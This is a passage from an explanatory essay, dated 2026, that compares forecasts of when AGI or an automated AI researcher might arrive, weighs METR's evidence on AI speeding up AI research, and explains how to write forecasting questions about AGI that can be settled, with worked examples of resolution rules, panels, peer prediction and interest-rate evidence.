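The project's dates have also moved a lot. According to FutureSearch, which had contributed to the original forecast, Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms the best engineers at an AI company slipped to 2029 during 2025, and Lifland's slipped to about 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for a similar milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed, but the dates jumped in November.

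Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives. But a median that moves by three years in three months isn't precise, and it could move back.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR's estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI would therefore account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's figure of a 1.7-fold speedup from AI.

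This surprised the project's forecasters. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. They responded mainly by moving their forecast dates earlier, but a result this surprising may partly reflect measurement error.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of the 1.4 acceleration too, it contributes a factor of only about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The lower estimate would therefore not be very surprising.

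Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other weaknesses that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period that METR used for comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and even if each employee feels 12 times as fast, the company as a whole doesn't necessarily speed up by that much.

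Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His reason is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's word for what the hidden evidence showed.

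The other two leading companies have reported less acceleration. OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, as Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and investment.

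Google's leaders sound more excited than that report. On 14 October, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already improving how fast Google trained and released models. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes both men. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

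These remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report. A company can release models more often without its yearly progress speeding up, and AI may have become more useful between the report and the interview. But the measurement Google published in October deserves more weight until the company updates it, because its leaders have offered only descriptions since.

The cause of the acceleration at Anthropic is also disputed. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of it came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the improvement. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. The economists and METR could both be right, since companies also spend money on staff,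 data and experiments.

AI seems to be speeding up AI research, but the evidence for a doubling comes from one company. A factor of 1.7 is probably too high for the industry as a whole.

### From an AI researcher to AI that beats every expert

Even if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI may not arrive before 2028. A company that had SAR in September 2027 would have less than four months to turn an AI that is excellent at one profession into one that outperforms experts in virtually all of them. Forecasters who think so fast a transition is likely expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate.

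Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two questions. He changed his mind a lot about how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately about whether an explosion will follow. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps:

1. More capable AI does more research work.
2. More research work increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
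3. More effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson thinks the recent evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first step and somewhat strengthens the case for the third. The second is more doubtful, because a company with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running into this limit. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest version of the objection, but the limit could still apply later. METR didn't foresee a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and changed its mind several times during the assessment.

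### Whether success on long tasks carries over to ordinary work

METR also measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continues, they will reach about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, by the end of 2027.

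The AI Futures Project once called METR's time-horizon benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. By August 2026 its forecasters were looking for alternatives. They wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

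Naam objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real ones. Using data from inside the companies, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task's length by timing a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

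In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a simple S-shaped (logistic) curve to these figures gives a rough idea of how the length of task that AI can handle has changed:

| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Time to double |
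|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2¼ hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is extrapolated from much longer tasks, although its October figure agrees with Naam's. The two rows suggest that Naam and METR disagree partly because they look at different success rates. At a 50% success rate, AI is improving quickly on real work too, though not quite as fast as on METR's tasks, while at 80% it has barely improved. If both trends continued to the end of 2027, OpenAI's agents would complete half of the tasks that take a person two days, but they would be 80% reliable only on tasks of less than half an hour.

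Which success rate matters depends on the work. An AI that succeeds half the time is very useful if a researcher can check the result in a minute and try again. It is much less useful to a company that wants to lay off the researcher. SAR by 2027 therefore looks harder to reach than the 27-hour figure suggests. However, OpenAI's data may understate progress, because people tend to give a tool harder tasks as they come to trust it.

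Performance also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its finished models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at this, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Designing a good test takes research taste, which the AI Futures Project treats as the main obstacle to SAR, so METR's findings are probably more relevant to the project's forecast than a high score on a coding benchmark.

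*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar reason for caution. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models on the results.

### Those who expect later dates

Gary Marcus rejected the whole approach of AI 2027, calling it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". When its forecast dates slipped, he argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that its problems should have been clear from the start and that its reasoning was thin. The dates have since moved earlier again, so the postponement is no longer much of an argument against it. His complaint about the reasoning still has some force, since forecasts that change this much must depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. Marcus also uses a different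 standard, as his ten-task bet with Miles Brundage shows.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a crucial difference between him and Lifland is how strongly they think benchmark gains indicate progress towards AGI. A new record on a coding test should therefore change Lifland's forecast much more than Erdil's. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later, so their accuracy does little to help choose between early and late dates.

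Others think AI is missing a particular ability. Ilya Sutskever, for example, forecasts 5 to 20 years until AI can learn as well as a person. Someone who expects SAR in 2027 can reply that automated researchers would work on this problem, but then the forecast depends on those researchers solving it within months.

Only some targets require physical skill, and SAR and AI that automates white-collar work are not among them. Lin expects superhuman AI by the end of 2027 but thinks a shortage of robots will delay the automation of physical jobs. A forecaster whose definition of AGI includes physical work, such as repairing a boiler, could agree with everything he says about software and still give a much later date.

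Economists often ask when businesses will change how they work, which can take far longer than building the technology. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years after the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Alexander also expects a delay, and by his reader's account gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people like him, who see AI as a normal technology, prefer market indicators to trends in capabilities. Market indicators are sensible for tracking AI's economic effects, but they could miss an AI system that a company used only internally to do research.

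### Whether a deliberate slowdown would delay the date

The AI Futures Project's percentages apply only if there is no substantial slowdown, and news stories tend to omit this condition. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule out TED-AI before 2028, the project's range of 35% to 65% becomes 28% to 52%.

Even a moderate slowdown could push SAR past this deadline. If SAR would otherwise arrive in September 2027, nine months from now, halving the pace of progress would delay it to about June 2028. At Anthropic, METR estimates, halving the current pace would only return it to that of 2024 and most of 2025.

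AI companies have supported a slowdown, but it is less clear so far that they have slowed down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. METR was at Anthropic before and after the essay, and still found in October that the company was advancing at about twice its earlier pace. Even if one company slowed down, it might make little difference to a question about whether anyone builds AGI by a given date, because the answer depends on the fastest developer that keeps going.

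### Comparing forecasts with the same target

The table groups the forecasts by target. Some forecasters didn't say whether they assumed no slowdown, and two of the figures are single published dates treated as medians.

| Target | Forecaster | Chance before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues | Over 50% |
| AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% |
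| AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% |
| Broadly superhuman AI | Lin | About 50% |
| Superhuman AI | Sentinel | A little under 50% |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander | 25% |
| AI that learns as well as a person | Sutskever | Very low |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasters are predicting different things. Someone can believe that AI will probably replace the best AI researchers in 2027 and that most office workers will still have jobs in 2035. Mowshowitz presents his forecast as a correction to the AI Futures Project's, but the two may be only 10 or 20 percentage points apart on the same target. Sentinel, Lin and the AI Futures Project are also close on superhuman AI, if they mean roughly the same thing by it.

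Alexander's forecast shows that some of the disagreement is real. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks could also do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so he can't consistently give it more than the 25% chance he gives AI that can do those jobs. His figure would therefore be at least 10 points below the lowest in the AI Futures Project's range and at least 40 below the highest. He may have made his forecast before METR's report and might now go higher, but Erdil would presumably give the same target much less than 25%.

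OpenAI's task data could help settle the remaining disagreement during 2027. If SAR is coming that year, AI's success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours should rise from 35% to well above 80%, including on work that is hard to check. A rate still near 50% next autumn would be hard to reconcile with forecasts of SAR by the end of that year.

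## How to write a question about AGI that can be settled

Nobody can settle the bare question "Will AGI arrive before 2028?" without making several choices that its writer left open. A careful writer makes them in advance, in roughly this order:

1. Decide what decision the forecast should inform.
2. Choose a target that matters for that decision.
3. Name the evidence and who will produce it.
4. Name the resolver and a fallback.
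5. Set the deadline and a rule for dating the event.
6. List borderline cases and how each one resolves.
7. Test the draft on events that have already happened.

### The decision and the target

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often mix up: a capability exists, products and workplaces use it, and its effects show up in the economy or in national security. The gaps between these stages can be long. American manufacturing took two to four decades to become much more productive after factories first adopted electricity, though software spreads faster. The stage that matters depends on who is using the forecast. An accounting firm thinking of hiring trainees in 2027 needs to know whether AI will be able to do their jobs by the time they qualify. A security agency may have to act as soon as one company has a dangerous system, long before customers can buy it. In wargames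 held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Sarma and colleagues also think officials underuse forecasts because they can't tell from a probability alone whether their own choices would change it. A government considering limits on AI training could request two forecasts, one assuming it imposes the limits and one assuming it doesn't, and later cancel the question whose assumption turned out to be false. A difference between the forecasts wouldn't prove that limits work, because a government might impose them only if AI was already advancing unusually fast.

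### The evidence

Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* gives an example of tightening a question. "Will Congress do a good job?" first becomes "Will Congress's approval rating be above 40% on 1 December?" and then "Will a particular newspaper's tracker show that rating above 40% in its first update after 1 December?"

The last version is easy to check, but it depends on the tracker. One Polymarket contract relied on a website that tracked government spending cuts. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that the site showed more than the required $3 billion but that its figures were false, so voters had to choose between following the contract's rules and going by the true figures. In another case, a16z crypto reports, someone allegedly edited the online map that decided a contract on territory in Ukraine. By default, Metaculus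 assumes that a question is about the true answer unless its author stresses that it is about what the source reports. An author who wants the true answer should name fallback sources.

The evidence needed to settle a question about AGI may not exist unless somebody pays for it. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of paid work across 44 occupations, out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Any question that relied on a GDPval score for Astra would have been left unresolved. Forecasting sites are unlikely to run such tests themselves. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* rule out most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and a serious test of an AI system takes far longer.

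### The resolver and the dates

Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made of cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to decide. The two sides can agree on an arbiter more easily at the start, when neither knows whom the choice will favour. The question should also name a replacement in case the arbiter leaves their company or deletes their account.

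Knowing the purpose of a question helps the arbiter settle it. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* recommends that intent should guide the ruling when the wording is ambiguous. One sentence is enough to state the intent, such as "This question is meant to track whether employers could replace most remote staff."

A question should give both the date by which an event must happen and the date by which it must be confirmed. In late May 2026 Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoin, but it didn't disclose the sale until a filing on 1 June. Polymarket had a contract on whether Strategy would sell any by 31 May. Voters settled it as No, and Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't qualify. When Protos reported on the case, traders were disputing the ruling for a second time. They had a good argument, because the rules referred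 to the date of the sale, not the date of its disclosure.

An AI company could finish a system in December 2027 and reveal it in February 2028, leading to a dispute over whether it counts as arriving before 2028. The question writer can prevent this by setting separate dates for the event, the evidence and the ruling. A question about an announcement needs only one date. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, used the date of a government's declaration, regardless of when the government said the system was built.

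### Borderline cases

*How to write forecasting questions*, whose author has created nearly 200 markets, describes a template with separate lists for what makes a question resolve as Yes, No and N/A (cancelled). Writing the list for No often turns up cases that fit none of the lists, even though it can look redundant.

Metaculus also recommends the Clairvoyance Test, from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if somebody who could see the future would know for certain whether the event happened. The bare question about AGI fails because a clairvoyant could describe every AI system of 2027 in perfect detail and still not know whether to answer Yes. Writers can also test a question by applying it to a past date. September 2026 is a good choice because prominent people said then that AGI had arrived and others disagreed.

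### An announcement question, tested and repaired

A first draft might be "Will an AI company announce before 2028 that it has achieved AGI?" At a briefing in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company had reached AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), quoting The New Stack, reports that somebody there asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His reply makes No the more convincing answer, but people could still argue for Yes because the draft doesn't require a formal declaration.

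Specifying that executives' statements count doesn't help much. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* accepted "statements from key executives" made on release, and resolved No without obvious trouble in August 2025. A question about Astra with the same wording would probably have caused a dispute.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a different problem, because he declared that another company's model was AGI. He had also deleted an earlier post with a different number of chips, as Roytburg notes, so the rules should cover statements that somebody later removes. A repaired version could read:

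> Will an AI company state in writing before 1 January 2028 (UTC) that it has built AGI? This question resolves Yes if a company publishes on its own website, or files with a regulator, a statement in the company's name that a system it developed is "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". The statement counts even if the company later deletes it, unless the company withdraws it as an error within seven days. Otherwise, the question resolves No. Interviews, briefings, slogans, personal opinions, social media posts and statements about another company's system do not count.

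Brockman's and Huang's remarks clearly don't count under these rules, but a company can also easily avoid a Yes. Metaculus's checklist for approving questions discourages any that depend on somebody saying particular words, such as whether the losing candidate in a presidential election will concede, because public figures under pressure often choose vaguer words. This version is therefore useful mainly to people who care about the declaration itself, such as a lawyer whose client has a contract that mentions one.

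### A checklist, tested and repaired

Suppose the draft requires one system to score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 and 70% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra met the second condition, but it met the first with only one of its two test setups, so the question could be settled as either Yes or No. Specifying the standard setup would fix this and make the answer No.

But a system could pass both tests without being AGI, so the target needs repair too. The accounting firm would learn more from a test of paid work:

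> Can an AI system that was on sale by 31 December 2027 match experienced freelancers at remote work? A named independent tester, paid in advance, buys 200 jobs across 20 listed occupations. Both the AI and a freelancer do each job, and the client chooses the better result without knowing who did it. The question resolves Yes if clients choose the AI's work at least 90 times. The tester reports by 30 June 2028. The question resolves N/A if neither the tester nor the named substitute completes the test.

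If the pass mark is 90 wins out of 200 jobs, an AI exactly as good as the freelancers would pass about 93% of the time, and a weaker AI that wins 35% of jobs on average would almost never pass. If the AI instead had to win at least five of the ten jobs in at least 18 of the 20 occupations, one as good as the freelancers would pass less than 1% of the time, because it would fall short in too many occupations by chance. The drawback of the 90-win mark is that an AI could fail every job in two occupations, match the freelancers in the rest, and still pass about half the time.

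Nobody ran a test like this on Astra in September, and its published scores don't show how the model would have done. The question can be settled only if the tester has the money to run the test before the deadline.

### A judged question, tested and repaired

In September, the answer to "Will a panel of experts agree that AGI existed before 2028?" would have depended on which experts were on the panel. Huang said Yes. The economist Basil Halperin, judging by the list of ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had recently asked an older OpenAI model to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

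The repair is to name the panel and give it a narrower question:

> Seven named people, none with a financial interest in an AI company or in this question, vote by secret ballot on one statement: "By 31 December 2027, an AI system existed that could have done a typical remote worker's job for six months, with no more supervision than a new employee needs, in most of the occupations listed below." The question resolves Yes if at least five agree and No otherwise. They vote by 31 March 2028 and publish their reasons. Named substitutes replace anyone who withdraws.

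Based on the September evidence, the panel would probably have voted No. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflows with several steps, and nobody had seen it do a job for six months. But the repaired version has a mistake, because a system released in December 2027 would have been in use for only three months when the panel voted, and might fail for lack of time. Moving the vote to September 2028 would fix this.

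### What precise wording costs

All three repaired questions are easier to settle than the original, but each covers less of what people mean by AGI. The size of the gap depends on two things: how often the question would resolve Yes without the event people care about, and how often it would resolve No despite it. If E is the event and Y is a Yes,

P(Y) = P(E) × P(Y if E) + P(not E) × P(Y if not E)

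Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to do most office work before 2028. The other figures below are also invented:

| Question | P(Y if E) | P(Y if not E) | P(Y) | P(E) after a Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy checklist | 95% | 40% | 51% | 37% |
| Formal announcement | 30% | 3% | 8% | 71% |

The same belief about AI leads to a forecast of 51% on one question and 8% on the other. A Yes on the announcement question is less likely, but she would learn much more from it.

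Sarma and colleagues argue that precise criteria probably make market dates too early. Platforms have to define AGI as something they can verify, which makes the target narrower and easier to reach. Market dates are therefore earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions. The easy checklist in the table shows this effect.

A narrow target can include an odd requirement that delays resolution, as Metaculus's lists do with the Atari game and the model Ferrari. Such requirements may help explain why its forecasters seem to expect superintelligence before "general" AI. Questions that depend on a company announcing AGI can also resolve late, or never, if companies avoid the term.

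RAND's argument holds for easy lists but not for every list. For each item, the writer should consider whether an AI could already be doing most office work without a published result showing that it passed that item. If so, the item will probably make the question settle too late.

### Sets of smaller questions

A writer can also leave out the word AGI. For vague topics, Metaculus suggests several specific questions instead of one. Its example replaces the decline of the United States as a world power with questions about its rank by GDP, the dollar's role as a reserve currency and the national debt. A set for AI in 2027 might look like this:

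| Subject | Possible question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Will METR report that a public model completes 80-hour software tasks half the time? | Success may not carry over to messier work |
| Research automation | Will AI make over half of a leading lab's code changes without a person steering? | Only the lab has the data |
| Employment | Will the official number of American bookkeepers fall 20% below its 2026 average? | A recession could cause it, and employers react slowly |
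| Revenue | Will a company with one human worker reach $1 billion in yearly sales? | Contractors may do much of the work |

The first two are close to warning signs that Sarma and colleagues propose for governments: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues from 27 hours, public models will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. Whether the second sign has appeared depends heavily on how one measures it, since AI writes most of Google DeepMind's code but seldom without a person's help.

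The last question is close to the company-building test, which Huang said in March that AI had passed. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that such a billion-dollar business remains "a hypothetical" until somebody builds one.

A set of questions gives no single probability of AGI, but the accounting firm can give most weight to the question about bookkeepers, and a security agency to the one about research automation. The answers can also differ in informative ways, for example if the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold while employment hardly changes.

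### A panel with a published rubric

Another way to avoid deciding whether AGI has arrived is to have a panel score the best system every year against a fixed rubric, such as the ten abilities in the AGI definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Forecasters then predict the score. Panel members should score separately before any discussion, and the median should be the official result, so that one enthusiast can't move it far.

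The panel can also practise by scoring old models. If it scored GPT-5 at 70% instead of the published 57%, its scores wouldn't be comparable with the original ones, and the question's pass mark would have to change before forecasting began. A rubric still reflects someone's view of which abilities matter, but forecasters can see that view in advance.

### Peer prediction

For questions that may never have a checkable answer, *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) suggests interim methods, including peer prediction, which scores people by comparing their answers with each other's. The paper recommends labelling such scores as provisional and keeping them separate from verified facts.

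The best-known version is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

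Suppose 100 researchers vote in 2028 on whether AGI existed before that year, and 40 say Yes. The Yes voters predicted that 40% would say Yes, and the No voters predicted 20%. The geometric averages of all the predictions are about 26% for Yes and 71% for No. A Yes answer scores ln(0.40/0.26), or about +0.42, and a No answer scores ln(0.60/0.71), or about −0.17. Yes scores higher, despite being the minority answer, because it was more common than predicted.

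This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes that AGI exists will usually expect more Yes votes than a sceptic does, so she expects her answer to be surprisingly common. Unlike the token votes that settle disputes on Polymarket, this method doesn't reward people just for matching the majority.

The method has serious problems as a way to settle AGI contracts:

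- The proof that honesty pays assumes that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Researchers who disagree about AGI often just define it differently.
- A group can cheat by agreeing to vote Yes while predicting that few people will.
- Even if everyone is honest, the result is what the voters believe, and they may all be wrong.
- The scores reward individual voters and don't decide the contract. If the surprisingly common answer decided it, the contract above would pay Yes after 60% of the panel voted No, and traders would be furious.

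Peer prediction is probably more useful for paying panel members to report their honest opinions than for choosing the final answer.

### Real interest rates

Bond markets offer an estimate that needs no definition or panel. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would be high. The standard model is

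r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. Rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go well or very badly. In 2023 long-term real rates were low, and the three economists concluded that markets didn't expect such AI for decades.

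In September 2026, Halperin still saw no sign in interest rates of the growth that AI companies had promised. That is good evidence that investors weren't confident of explosive growth, but weaker evidence against a moderate chance of it. If investors saw a 20% chance that yearly growth would jump from 2% to 10% at the start of 2028, Halperin's rule of one point of interest for each point of growth implies that the ten-year real rate should rise by 0.2 × 8 × 0.9, or about 1.4 points. The rise of three to four points since 2021 could include that increase as well as the effects of government borrowing and spending on data centres.

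Even the direction of the effect is open to dispute. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Rates could also stay low if most of the gains go to a few rich owners of AI companies, who save much of their income. Halperin suggests that yields have fallen after big model releases because the models disappointed investors, but saving by worried workers could cause the same fall.

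Investors might also be wrong. A few who expect AGI can't easily correct the price of government debt, because they would have to bet huge sums and might wait years for others to agree with them. You also can't tell from a ten-year interest rate whether investors expect AGI in 2027 or 2029, so it is a poor guide to a question with a deadline before 2028.

### Questions written by AI

AI systems can now write ordinary forecasting questions about as well as people do. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents then judged whether each was interesting, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically, and 1,499 remained after this screening and the removal of duplicates.

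An expert checked a random 100 of the surviving questions and found that three needed cancelling. From this, the researchers estimate that 3.9% of the surviving questions need cancelling, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.1% to 8.4%. Another group of forecasters rejected 8% of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and a further 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

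All three questions that needed cancelling lacked the data to settle them. A government shutdown had stopped one source from collecting it, and the permitted sources for the other two questions had never published the required figures. Human writers of AGI checklists make the same mistake when they rely on a test that nobody plans to run.

Bosse and colleagues also had AI agents settle the questions, with an estimated error rate of 4.9%. The agents missed two of the three questions that needed cancelling. The main model tended to rely on snippets from search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. This could lead to a wrong settlement in a dispute over what a company's president said.

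Raw drafts are much worse than you would expect from these figures. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 745,000 questions from news articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Of the questions selected after that, more than 40% gave away the answer. Only 7% of the drafts made it into the final set, partly because the researchers also removed questions with numerical answers.

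Both projects used older models, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the first project's questions had to settle within about three months and were mostly about subjects such as regulation, court cases and wars. Error rates for questions about AGI are likely to be higher, because the meaning of "AGI" is disputed and the evidence may not exist yet. AI may be more useful here for criticizing draft questions than for writing them. Someone with a draft could have several AI agents search for past events, or invent future ones, for which the rules would support both a yes and a no, and then fix the wording before anybody bets.
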